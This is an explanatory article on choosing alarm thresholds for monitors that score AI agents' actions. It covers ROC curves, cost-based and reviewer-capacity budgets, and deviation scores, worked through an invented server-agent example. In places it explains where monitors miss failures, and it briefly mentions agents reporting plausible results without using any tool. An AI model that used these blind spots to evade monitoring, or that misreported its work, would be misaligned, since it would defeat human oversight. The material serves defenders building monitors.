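# Setting Alarm Thresholds for Monitoring AI Agents

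## What an alarm threshold decides

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending requests to other software. A monitor is a second system that follows the agent's work and gives each action, or each whole task, a numerical score, with higher scores for more suspicious behaviour. The alarm threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm, which may stop the agent, start a stronger check or bring in a human reviewer. Raising the threshold interrupts less healthy work but lets through more failures, meaning outcomes the operator has decided the monitor must catch.

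Operators could instead ask a person to approve every action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The default for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers is now an automatic mode in which a classifier does much of the checking. Anthropic's announcement of the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may exist because most individual requests are harmless. Agents can also produce far more activity than any team could read. The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents covered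 tens of millions of runs in five months.

### From a score to a decision

Many monitors are language models instructed to rate what they read. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such monitors, uses a prompt that calls for a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The prompt includes a suggestion to treat the score as the probability that the agent's plan contains something unethical, and an instruction to use precise values, not just multiples of 5 or 10. Precision is useful because a monitor that only ever answered 10, 20 or 30 would leave the operator few places to put a threshold. A yes-or-no verdict has a built-in threshold that the operator cannot move. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests monitors that see an agent's tool calls but not its private reasoning, found that a score from 1 to 10 did significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict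 when false alarms had to be rare.

A monitor can also score an action by how far its outcome differs from what a model predicted. A large difference is a reason to investigate, and *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) notes that the fault may lie in the environment or in the agent's perception of it. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a learned model predicts a robot's next several states, and the monitor later compares them with what happened. The prediction error stayed largely flat in normal operation, so a simple threshold on it was enough to flag abnormal situations.

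Whatever its origin, the score is only indirect evidence. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, point out that in an ideal setting human experts would judge every output, whereas a working monitor has an approximate signal and must turn it into one of two responses, alarm or silence. They do this with a single threshold that stays the same at every step. (Their signal is a probability of safety, so their alarm goes off when the number falls below the threshold; subtracting it from one gives a score that rises with suspicion.)

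Two possible states of the task and two possible responses give four results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | Correct alarm | Miss |
| **Healthy task** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The false alarm rate is the share of healthy tasks that set off an alarm. The detection rate is the share of failures that do, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. An operator can also compute these rates per action. For a failure that unfolds over several steps, the detection delay is the time from the start of the failure to the alarm.

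People often confuse the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe runs that set off an alarm, with the share of alarms that are false. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors fell on safe runs. The monitors' precision, the share of alarms that are failures, was therefore between about 42% and 61%. Precision depends on how rare failures are as well as on the monitor, and little can be inferred from these figures about the false alarm rate. Yan and colleagues also sorted the 510 alarms by score and found false and correct ones mixed throughout. A higher threshold would have removed some false alarms but also missed some real failures.

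### One action on a company's servers

In this example, which uses invented figures, a company's agent operates its servers by restarting services, moving workloads between machines and changing settings. Each day the agent does 2,000 tasks of 10 actions each, and 4 of those tasks fail. A simulator, which here means any model that predicts the outcome of an action, forecasts the server load that each action will produce. The deviation is the difference between the predicted and actual load, and the score is the absolute value of the deviation.

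The deviation of healthy actions follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, so about two thirds of them land within 1 point of the forecast. In a failed task, one action goes wrong, which shifts the mean of that action's deviation by 4 points but leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

Suppose the simulator forecasts a load of 62 points after the agent moves a database, and the actual load is 64.5, so the score is 2.5. That score would raise an alarm at a threshold of 2 but not at 3. The operator can't tell from the score alone which response is correct, because about 1.2% of healthy actions score higher than 2.5 and about 7% of failed actions score lower. Any threshold will therefore misclassify some actions.

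The normal distribution gives both error rates. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For a threshold of t points, the false alarm rate is 2 × (1 − Φ(t)), where the factor of two counts deviations in both directions. The detection rate is very nearly Φ(4 − t).

| Threshold | False alarm rate (healthy actions) | Detection rate (failed actions) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
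| 2 points | 4.6% | 98% | 2% |
| 3 points | 0.27% | 84% | 16% |
| 4 points | 0.006% | 50% | 50% |

Detection falls by more with each increase in the threshold. Raising it from 2 points to 3 cuts false alarms by a factor of 17 and lowers detection by 14 percentage points. Raising it from 3 to 4 cuts false alarms by a factor of about 43 but lowers detection by 34 percentage points. A threshold of 4 points is at the centre of the failed actions, so half of them fall below it. The 0.27% false-alarm rate at 3 points may not be small in practice, since the monitor has ten chances to be wrong in each task and healthy tasks outnumber failures by about 500 to 1.

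### The curve behind the table

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the three rows of the table are three points on it. The curve starts where the threshold is so high that nothing sets off an alarm and ends where it is so low that everything does. If the score carries no information, the curve is a diagonal line along which the two rates are equal, so a monitor that catches 10% of failures also raises alarms on 10% of healthy tasks. The better the score, the further the curve bends towards the corner where the monitor catches every failure and raises no false alarms.

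The name comes from radar, where engineers in the Second World War had to tell aircraft from noise on a screen. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out the mathematics of signal detection theory in 1954, and psychologists began using it the same year to study human perception. The theory separates two things that a raw count of errors combines: how well the evidence distinguishes signal from noise, and how readily the observer responds to it. In a monitor, the score determines the first and the threshold determines the second.

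Changing the threshold moves the operator along the curve, but only a different score can raise the curve itself. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small language model as it solved mathematics problems, using two scores. One came from a separate model trained to judge each step, and the other was the solver's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation. At a target false alarm rate of around 30%, the separate judge caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the solver's confidence caught about half. Changing the threshold on the solver's confidence could not close that gap without causing more false alarms. In the worst case, the score carries no signal and no threshold helps. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* reports that every detector built on prediction error entirely missed periodic sensor drift.

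Researchers often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC for single actions of the server agent is about 0.995, but an operator who sets the threshold at 4 points still misses half of all failures.

An AUROC can mislead because it averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, including rates of 50% or 80% that no operator would tolerate. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a monitor whose score accumulates the error in predicting each next step of an agent's run, and set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 5%. On 1,882 runs recorded by another research group, 771 of them failures, the AUROC was 0.745, but the monitor detected only 4.8% of the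 failures, about as many as an alarm that went off at random on 5% of runs. On a second outside collection, the AUROC was similar, at 0.779, but the monitor detected 31.1% of the unsafe runs. The detection rate at the intended false alarm rate is therefore a better basis for choosing between monitors.

### Fixing one error and minimising the other

A curve shows the available thresholds but not which one to use. The usual way of choosing goes back to Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep errors rare in the long run, rather than trying to find out whether any single hypothesis is true. Their example of such a rule is to compute a number from the observed facts and reject the hypothesis if the number exceeds a threshold. This rule can reject a true hypothesis or accept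 a false one. They compared the choice between these errors to the question of whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one, which they thought could not be settled by mathematics. But once the rate of rejecting true hypotheses is fixed, mathematics can be used to find the rule that accepts false ones as rarely as possible.

Applied to agents, the hypothesis is that the task is healthy, and rejecting it means raising an alarm. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that may be pursuing a hidden objective, writes the aim in just this form. With s for the score, q for the threshold and α for the highest false alarm rate the operator will accept:

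maximise Pr(s > q | failure), subject to Pr(s > q | healthy) ≤ α.

The cap α is the false-alarm budget. Operators could instead cap misses and minimise false alarms, but capping false alarms suits the data they have. The server agent produces 1,996 healthy tasks and 4 failures a day, so the company can measure the false alarm rate within days but would need months for a comparable estimate of the detection rate. Dubey's monitor learns only from healthy runs, which are enough to set its threshold but not to estimate how many failures it will catch.

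Neyman and Pearson also proved that the best score is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under failure divided by its probability under health. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states that when the alarm is raised for large enough values of this ratio, no other test with the same false alarm rate detects more. For a server failure that pushes the load up by 4 points, the ratio for a deviation of d points is e^(4d − 8). At 2 points the ratio is 1, so the reading is equally probable under failure and health. At 3 points it is about 55. Because the ratio always grows with d, a threshold on the deviation is the best possible rule in this case.

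The guarantee holds only for one fully specified kind of failure. In Neyman and Pearson's first example, a normal distribution whose mean has moved, the best rule for upward shifts differs from the best rule for downward ones, and no single rule is best for both. The server monitor's rule, which ignores the direction of the deviation, is a compromise. If the company knew that failures only raise the load, it could count only upward deviations, lower the threshold from 3 points to about 2.8 at the same false alarm rate of 0.27%, and catch 89% of failures instead of 84%. For a suspicion score from a language model, nobody can write down the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, so experiments are needed to find out whether the score ranks cases as the ratio would.

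### The order of decisions

The company sets the threshold late in the process. It first has to define what counts as a failure (for example, an overloaded server or any change to a machine outside the request), because neither rate has a meaning until it does. It then chooses what to predict and how to turn the deviation into a score, which fixes the curve. Next, it sets the false-alarm budget based on how many alarms the reviewers can handle and how much harm a missed failure would do, and it must state whether the budget applies to actions or to tasks.

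The operator can find the threshold only after setting a budget for false alarms. It is the lowest threshold that stays within the budget on a calibration set, a collection of recorded tasks with known outcomes, kept apart from those used to build and test the monitor. For a budget of 1% of healthy actions, the server example gives a threshold of 2.58 points and a detection rate of about 92%. If 92% is too low, the company can improve the monitor's scoring or enlarge the budget, and a quick second check on each alarm may make a larger budget practical. Once the monitor is running, any change to the agent, the simulator or the servers can shift the distributions used to set the threshold, so the operator has to measure again.

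## Choosing what to predict and how to measure the deviation

The server monitor described above predicts one number, the load. Moving a database also changes which files exist on two machines, whether a health check passes and what the command prints, and any of these can go wrong while the load comes out as forecast. A deviation can only reveal a fault in something that the monitor both predicts and measures, so no threshold can make up for an outcome that the company left out. (All figures for the company are again invented.)

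### Numbers, sets, states and text

The absolute difference used for the load also works for other numbers, such as free disk space, but counts that vary widely in size need a ratio. Changing 1,010 rows instead of 1,000 is a small error and changing 20 instead of 10 is a large one, but the absolute difference is 10 in both cases. A count also doesn't show whether the agent acted on the right objects. If the agent deletes 400 active login sessions instead of 400 expired ones, the deviation in rows deleted is zero.

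Predicting which items an action will change catches that error. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate office software, takes a snapshot of the database before and after each task and lists every added, deleted or modified record. Each change must match an expected one or affect only a field that the benchmark ignores, such as a timestamp. Any other change counts as a side effect and fails the task. This strict rule works because each task runs alone in its own copy of the software. On a live server, other programs also write files, so the company would have to separate their changes from the agent's.

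The Jaccard distance is one measure of how much two sets differ. It is the number of items in only one of the sets divided by the number in either. Suppose the simulator expects changes to 100 files and the agent changes those and one more. The distance is 1/101, or about 0.01, even if the extra file holds the administrator passwords. It is safer to count unexpected items separately and give sensitive ones more weight. Plain sets also don't record repetition. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares the agent's successful writes with the expected ones as multisets, which record how often each item occurs, so making the same payment twice would count as an error.

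When the forecast is about a state, such as "the service is running" or "the tests pass", the deviation is 0 if the forecast was right and 1 if it was wrong. This measure is misleading when the state is too coarse. For example, a service can be running and still answer every request with an error page.

For text, a monitor can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The deviation is then one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the predicted and actual text. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses a similar distance to measure how far the text of a run lies from the text of trusted runs. But if the monitor predicts "database moved to server 12", the deviation for "database moved to server 21" is almost zero, and a correct message with different wording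 may have a larger one. If the output has a regular format, the company would do better to extract the server name and the status and compare those. The agent's own account of its work is weaker evidence than the output of a command. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* describes eight runs in which the agent used no tool but still reported a plausible result.

### Finding out what happened

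The actual outcome can be as hard to obtain as the forecast. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment built on the business software ServiceNow, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows running in the background. In one example, an agent assigns an employee an asset, bringing their total above three. A workflow then lowers the employee's clearance level, and another takes away any assets that require a higher level. The tool returns only a message that the assignment succeeded.

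A monitor that treats this reply as the actual outcome will find no deviation. The audit log, which records the old and new value of every changed field, would show the later changes. Letting agents read the log raised their task success rate by up to seven times, which suggests that the replies leave out a lot, but the experiment did not involve alarms. Gupta and colleagues point out that audit logs are also slow and costly to query and often require wider access rights. The server company might therefore read the log only after actions that are hard to undo.

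### Who makes the prediction

A separate simulator need not share the agent's misunderstandings. *MLE-World* (2026) is a language model that reads a machine-learning program, the list of installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It predicts the terminal output and the probability that the program will run cleanly. Such a simulator can miss whatever its training data left out. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that language models used as simulators mispredict the effects of actions absent from the recorded data, which matters because a monitor is most needed when an agent does something unusual. The models that Gupta and colleagues tested consistently failed to predict the cascading effects of hidden workflows. These errors can also cause false alarms, because a harmless workflow's effects will look like a deviation if the simulator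 didn't predict them.

The agent can make the forecast itself. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), a language model that controls a robot states what it expects to observe from each movement, then compares this with the next camera image and the robot's measured response. Such forecasts are good at exposing faults that arise between the agent's decision and its effect. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) follows a command through five stages of software to the program that runs it and checks for changes along the way. One type of change splits an argument in two, as can happen when a file name contains a space. Some changes are silent, meaning the result returned to the agent contains no error message. If the agent had predicted the deletion of one file called "old logs", a list of the files that actually disappeared would reveal the fault.

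The agent's forecast cannot reveal a mistake that affects both the forecast and the action. Suppose a user asks the server agent to restart the test server, and the agent confuses it with server 12, which serves customers. It predicts that server 12 will go down, return within 30 seconds and pass its health check. All of this happens, so every deviation is zero, but the customers lose their connections. A separate simulator that receives only the command would make the same correct forecast. To catch the error, the company must derive an expectation from the user's request, such as "only the test server restarts".

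A prediction and the evidence used to check it can also miss the same effect. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an agent predicts the state change from each action, then compares the prediction with the tool's reply and a running record of the task. If an effect is hidden, all three can agree and still be wrong. The system therefore also looks for later contradictions, such as a flag that was false before an action and true several steps afterwards. It forms a hypothesis about which action changed the flag and tests it in a fresh environment before storing it as a rule.

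An expectation based on the request can be written as a postcondition, a fixed condition that must hold after the action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) uses postconditions to find out whether a tool call worked when the reply is missing or ambiguous. For an invoice, the row must exist and contain the right invoice number and amount, because checking only that the row exists would let through a half-finished write. The result can be true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is needed because many databases take a moment to show an update, and a check made too early would make a good action look like a failure. A monitor should wait and check again when the result is unknown, since it will miss failures if it counts "unknown" as no deviation and raise alarms over slow databases if it counts it as a deviation.

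These checks reduced repeated actions in a simulated environment. When Mansoor and colleagues injected many faults into a task that ended with a welcome message to a customer, an agent that retried without checking repeated an action in 72% of 25 runs, compared with 20% for an agent that checked first. However, someone has to write the postconditions for each kind of task, and they cover only what that person thought of. For example, the check on a moved database may pass while a neighbouring service runs out of disk space.

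A model of normal behaviour learns what successful runs look like and scores a new run by its distance from them, so it doesn't need to forecast each action. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trains a model to judge whether a sequence of steps suits the task and whether it is well formed, and warns that averaging over steps dilutes the score of the one that went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* avoids this by giving a run the score of its least normal step. Models of normal behaviour will tend to miss mistakes that resemble ordinary work, and may flag sound solutions to unfamiliar tasks. They can also point to the wrong step. In one case from *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), steps 5, 6 and 7 all scored high, but only step 6 exceeded the threshold, and step 5, the root cause, fell just short.

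For the servers, a sensible combination is a simulator for the load, postconditions based on the request, and a list of changed files to catch what the postconditions leave out.

### Putting unlike deviations on one scale

A deviation of 2.5 load points, another of 40 milliseconds in response time and one unexpected file cannot go straight into the same score. The simplest remedy is to divide each by its healthy spread:

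z = (d − μ) / σ,

where d is the signed deviation, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over healthy actions. If healthy response times vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the 40 milliseconds become 2, while the load deviation stays at 2.5 because its standard deviation is 1 point. The company should estimate the spread separately for each type of action, since restarting a service disturbs the load more than reading a file does.

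This scaling works badly for rare events. Suppose 1% of healthy actions change one unexpected file and the rest change none. The standard deviation is then about 0.1, so an action that changes one unexpected file scores nearly 10. A score that high would almost never occur under a normal distribution, but here 1% of healthy actions reach it.

It also ignores the relationship between outcomes. The Mahalanobis distance D allows for correlation:

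D² = (d − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (d − μ),

where d is now a list of deviations, μ the list of their healthy means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each deviation varies and how they vary together. For two deviations x and y that have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).

Let x be the scaled deviation in load and y the scaled deviation in response time. The two usually rise together on healthy servers, so we assume a correlation of ρ = 0.8.

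| Load (x) | Response time (y) | Distance ignoring correlation | Mahalanobis distance | Share of healthy actions at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 11% |
| +2 | −2 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 2 in a billion |
| +4 | +4 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.01% |

Servers commonly respond more slowly when they are busier, so a busier server that responds faster than expected is very unusual. One possible reason is that it now answers every request with an error page. In the last row, which shows a real overload, the slow responses add little information beyond the load, so the distance is hardly more than the 4 that the load alone would give.

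The shares in the table are based on the assumption that healthy deviations follow a normal distribution. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Mahalanobis distance relies on the same assumption. Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data, because 10 outcomes require 55 variances and covariances, and 50 outcomes require 1,275.

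A third option is the negative log-probability of the outcome, −ln p, where p is the probability that the simulator gave to what then happened. If the simulator was 98% sure that a service would pass its health check, a failed check scores −ln 0.02 = 3.9. If it was only 60% sure, the same failed check scores 0.9. The measure therefore takes account of how confident the forecast was, which a deviation of 0 or 1 does not. It also gives the unexpected file a reasonable score of 4.6 (−ln 0.01) in place of the misleading 10. For a normally distributed deviation with a fixed spread, it ranks outcomes exactly as the scaled distance does, because

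−ln p(d) = (d − μ)² / (2σ²) + a constant.

With several correlated deviations, D² takes the place of the squared term.

For continuous quantities, p is a density, and its value depends on the units. Switching from milliseconds to seconds lowers every score by 6.9, which matters when the company adds response-time scores to health-check scores. It can avoid this by using the probability of a deviation at least as large as the one observed. A load deviation of 2.5 points has a probability of 1.2%, so it scores 4.4, slightly more than the failed health check. The company can add such scores if the outcomes are independent. Otherwise it should calculate the probability of each outcome given those already counted, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. For text, the score grows with length, and long texts score high because any particular wording is improbable. Averaging over words corrects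 for length, but a single wrong server name may barely change the average.

All of this depends on probabilities that someone has checked against real outcomes. Ward and colleagues cite earlier findings that models of normal data can assign high probability to anomalous inputs. They also compared several scores on robots that plug in data-centre cables, setting each threshold from healthy runs alone. The prediction error caught 87.5% of failures. The learned model's uncertainty about its own forecast, which is available before the outcome, caught 95.1% at about the same accuracy on healthy runs. They suggest that high uncertainty is a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar situation, because a forecast can match the outcome by luck. The test included only nine failures, so the gap amounts to less than one robot run.

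Scaled scores still need weights when they are combined. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* gives equal weight to a distance in the model's internal state, a flag for tool errors and the text distance. Tuning the weights would require labelled failures, and it added little when tried. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point for a company with four failures a day.

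### Surprise and harm

Every score so far measures surprise, but the company wants to prevent harm. Suppose the agent moves a database and the load is 55 points instead of the predicted 62, because someone had cancelled a nightly report. The deviation of 7 points is far above any threshold considered so far, but nothing is wrong. Now suppose a user asks the agent to free some disk space, and it deletes the company's only backups. The deviation is zero, because the simulator correctly predicted 300 gigabytes of free space, 40 missing files and no change in load.

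In the backup case, the simulator's forecast was already right, so a better simulator would not have helped. The company needs a rule that blocks any action the simulator predicts will delete a last backup. Harmless surprises are harder to remove. In the robot experiment, uncertainty rose when the robot made clumsy attempts to grab a cable, even though these did not count as failures. Ward and colleagues warn that a change in background colour might also set off a false alarm.

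The definition of failure also determines which alarms are false. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as anomalous if it fails, but also if it succeeds with unnecessary steps or continues after the task is finished. Under that definition, an alarm on a server agent that checks the same log five times is correct. If the company cares only about damage, the same alarm is false, and the monitor's measured false alarm rate rises even though its scores have not changed.

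### Errors that the agent repairs

An agent may also correct its own mistake before anyone could respond to an alarm. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used desktop software and websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help. They repaired 54.8% of errors in one collection of browser and desktop tasks and 32.8% in another of web tasks. The median repair took two steps in the first collection and three in the second, but the slowest repairs took 78 and 48 steps.

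The rate also varied by model, from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the browser and desktop tasks. A company that changes its agent's model may therefore need to reconsider which errors deserve an alarm. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), the rate was higher, with language models playing puzzle games later correcting 451 of 593 wrong conclusions about the rules (76%). That count covers only successful runs, where errors are more likely to have been corrected.

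Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they repaired some and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, so these figures do not show that waiting is better than stepping in. They also trained a predictor to estimate, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will recover. Depending on the model, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent never repaired.

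A repair in the study's sense removes the obstacle to the task but doesn't necessarily undo the damage. An agent can delete text it typed into the wrong field, but it can't take back an email it sent to the wrong customer. The server company could therefore count an overload as a failure only if it lasts for more than three actions, but count the deletion of a backup immediately. The grace period would spare reviewers some alarms but delay warnings about overloads that persist.

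### Observations that contradict the world model

A harmless surprise can still matter if the company relies on the simulator to show that actions are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems with three parts: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. The specification covers harm that the model predicts, such as the deleted backups. But the proof depends on the model being right, so if the model is wrong about the load, the guarantee no longer applies, and the model may also be wrong about something more important.

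They therefore suggest monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disabling the AI if any appear. Sudden shutdown can itself be dangerous, for example when the AI is controlling a moving car, so a trustworthy backup system should take over and bring things to a safe state. In their driving example, monitors check whether the assumptions about operating conditions still hold and switch to the backup if they do not. The backup has to satisfy only a smaller core of safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. For the server agent, the backup might be a simple script that stops all further changes and returns traffic to the last working configuration.

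The proposal does not specify how large a contradiction must be to trigger the backup. One outcome that a model rules out entirely is enough to refute it, but a model that gives probabilities rarely rules anything out. Healthy actions on the servers occasionally deviate by more than 3 points, so a deviation of that size does not prove the model wrong. Predicting a range instead, such as a load between 59 and 65, still requires choosing how wide the range should be. Dalrymple and colleagues do show how to allow for a fallible model in advance. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% over 10 actions and 37% over 1,000. The formula does not determine which observation should trigger the backup or what rate of false alarms is acceptable.

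## How many false alarms to accept

An operator can decide how many false alarms to accept by comparing the costs of false alarms and missed detections, or by working out how many alarms its reviewers can handle. The server company, whose figures are again invented, can do both and compare the results.

### A budget based on costs

Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a missed failure, and π the probability that an action is a failure, given what the monitor has observed. Raising an alarm wastes C_false if the action is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − π) × C_false. Staying silent has an expected cost of π × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

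π × C_miss > (1 − π) × C_false,

which rearranges to

π > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Researchers usually trace this rule to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Suppose a false alarm costs the company $20 in reviewing time and delay, and a miss costs $2,000. The break-even probability is 20/2,020, or just under 1%. An alarm that is right about 1 time in 100 breaks even, because 100 false alarms cost as much as one miss. This calculation assumes that a correct alarm costs nothing. If every review costs $20 whether or not it finds anything, the break-even probability rises slightly to 20/2,000, or 1%.

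The rule needs a probability, but few scores are probabilities. A suspicion score of 60 from a language model doesn't mean that 60% of such actions are failures. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a developer can calculate the threshold directly from the costs if the model's probabilities are calibrated (events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time) and the data are representative and plentiful. In its example, a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 5, and it gives the threshold as 1/5. That is the break-even point expressed as odds, and the equivalent probability is 1/6. With costs of 1 and 100, the two figures are almost the same, at 1/100 and 1/101.

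A company that knows how its scores are distributed can use the likelihood ratio instead. Dividing the first inequality by (1 − π) × C_miss gives π / (1 − π) > C_false / C_miss, where the left side is the odds of failure. By Bayes' theorem, these odds equal the odds before the observation multiplied by the likelihood ratio L. If b is the share of actions that fail, the rule becomes: raise an alarm when

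L > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − b) / b.

On the servers, 4 of 20,000 actions go wrong each day, so (1 − b) / b is 4,999. Multiplying this by a cost ratio of 1/100 gives a required likelihood ratio of about 50. For a monitor that ignores the direction of the deviation, the likelihood ratio of a deviation of t points is very nearly ½ × e^(4t − 8), with the ½ included because healthy deviations of that size occur in both directions and failures in only one. This ratio reaches 50 at 3.15 points. A threshold set there catches 80% of failures and raises about 32 false alarms a day.

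Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the base rate and the harm from each type of error affect the best decision only through a single ratio. If failures become half as common, the threshold should rise exactly as much as it would if each miss did half as much harm.

The cost of a miss is harder to estimate than the cost of a review. It should include only harm that an alarm could still prevent, which excludes most of the cost of an error that the agent repairs two steps later. It is also an average, so rare disasters can dominate it. If one failure in 1,000 destroys a database worth $1 million, that alone adds $1,000 to the average. The company may do better to set a separate threshold for actions that risk such losses. For deletions where a miss would cost $200,000, the rule gives a threshold of 2 points, assuming that deletions fail as often as other actions and produce similar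 deviations. The threshold for ordinary actions also depends on what happens after an alarm. It rises to 3.73 points if an alarm stops the agent and a needless stop costs $200.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, scored alarm policies on 125 hand-labelled actions of coding agents, with a penalty of 1 for sending a safe action to a reviewer, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. Sending almost everything to a reviewer gave the lowest total penalty. This result depended heavily on the choice of actions, since 83 of the 125 needed approval or blocking, and when most actions are dangerous, these penalties favour an alarm almost regardless of the score. Turan also had a language model label the actions in three different roles. It labelled 87 of them safe in the "pragmatic" role and only 45 in the "cautious"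 role, so the number of false alarms would differ greatly between the two sets of labels.

### A budget based on reviewers' time

Staff hours are easier to establish than the harm from a missed problem. Suppose the company's reviewers have a total of eight hours a day for false alarms and spend 12 minutes on each. They can handle 40 a day, so the false alarm budget is about 2% of the 1,996 healthy tasks.

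This budget depends on how much work the agent does. If the agent doubles its output and the company hires nobody, the budget falls to 1%, but the threshold from the cost rule doesn't change. The overall false alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for one kind of task. If the agent moves 100 databases a day and all 40 false alarms occur on those moves, the company is within its budget but interrupts 40% of healthy moves. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes two remedies: capping the false alarm rate of the worst-affected group of tasks, or giving each group its own budget.

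### How false alarms add up over a task

The reviewers' budget applies to tasks, but the server monitor scores actions. If a healthy action sets off an alarm with probability p, it stays silent with probability 1 − p. A task of n independent actions stays silent throughout with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the false alarm rate per task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the company mistakenly applied its 2% budget to each action, a healthy task of 10 actions would set off an alarm 18% of the time. That is about 365 false alarms a day, counting one per task, or nine times what the reviewers can handle. Gao reports that a rate of 5% per opportunity would cause false alarms for 23% of healthy units with 5 opportunities, 40% of those with 10 and 64% of those with 20.

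Retries also create more chances for a false alarm. In one of Gao's tests, an agent attempted each case ten times, and the case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered an alarm. A company whose agent retries failed requests should likewise decide whether its false-alarm budget covers each attempt or the whole request.

Actions within a task are rarely independent, and without independence the rate per task can lie anywhere between p and np (or 1, if np is larger than 1). It equals p when either every action in a task sets off an alarm or none does. It equals np when no task has more than one alarm, because the probabilities then add up. On the servers, a rate of 2% per action could mean false alarms in anywhere from 2% to 20% of tasks. If an unusually busy afternoon makes every load forecast in a task wrong, the alarms cluster and the rate per task moves towards 2%.

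To keep within a budget of α per task, the company can solve the formula for p:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n).

If 2% of tasks may raise a false alarm and each task has 10 actions, the false alarm rate per action, p, can be 0.202%. Dividing 2% by 10 gives 0.2%, which is nearly the same and keeps the rate per task within 2% even if false alarms on different actions are dependent, because the rate per task can never exceed 10p. The corresponding threshold is 3.09 points, which catches about 82% of failures. Allowing 2% per action would catch 95%, so keeping the reviewers' workload manageable lowers the detection rate by 13 percentage points.

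### When costs and capacity disagree

The table shows what the company would pay each day at different thresholds, with $20 for each false alarm and $2,000 for each miss.

| Threshold | False alarms a day | Failures caught (of 4) | Precision | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 points | 365 | 3.8 | 1.0% | $7,680 |
| 2.58 points | 191 | 3.7 | 1.9% | $4,430 |
| 3.09 points | 40 | 3.3 | 7.6% | $2,250 |
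| 3.15 points | 32 | 3.2 | 9.1% | $2,230 |
| 3.50 points | 9 | 2.8 | 23% | $2,650 |
| 4.00 points | 1 | 2.0 | 61% | $4,030 |
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | n/a | $8,000 |

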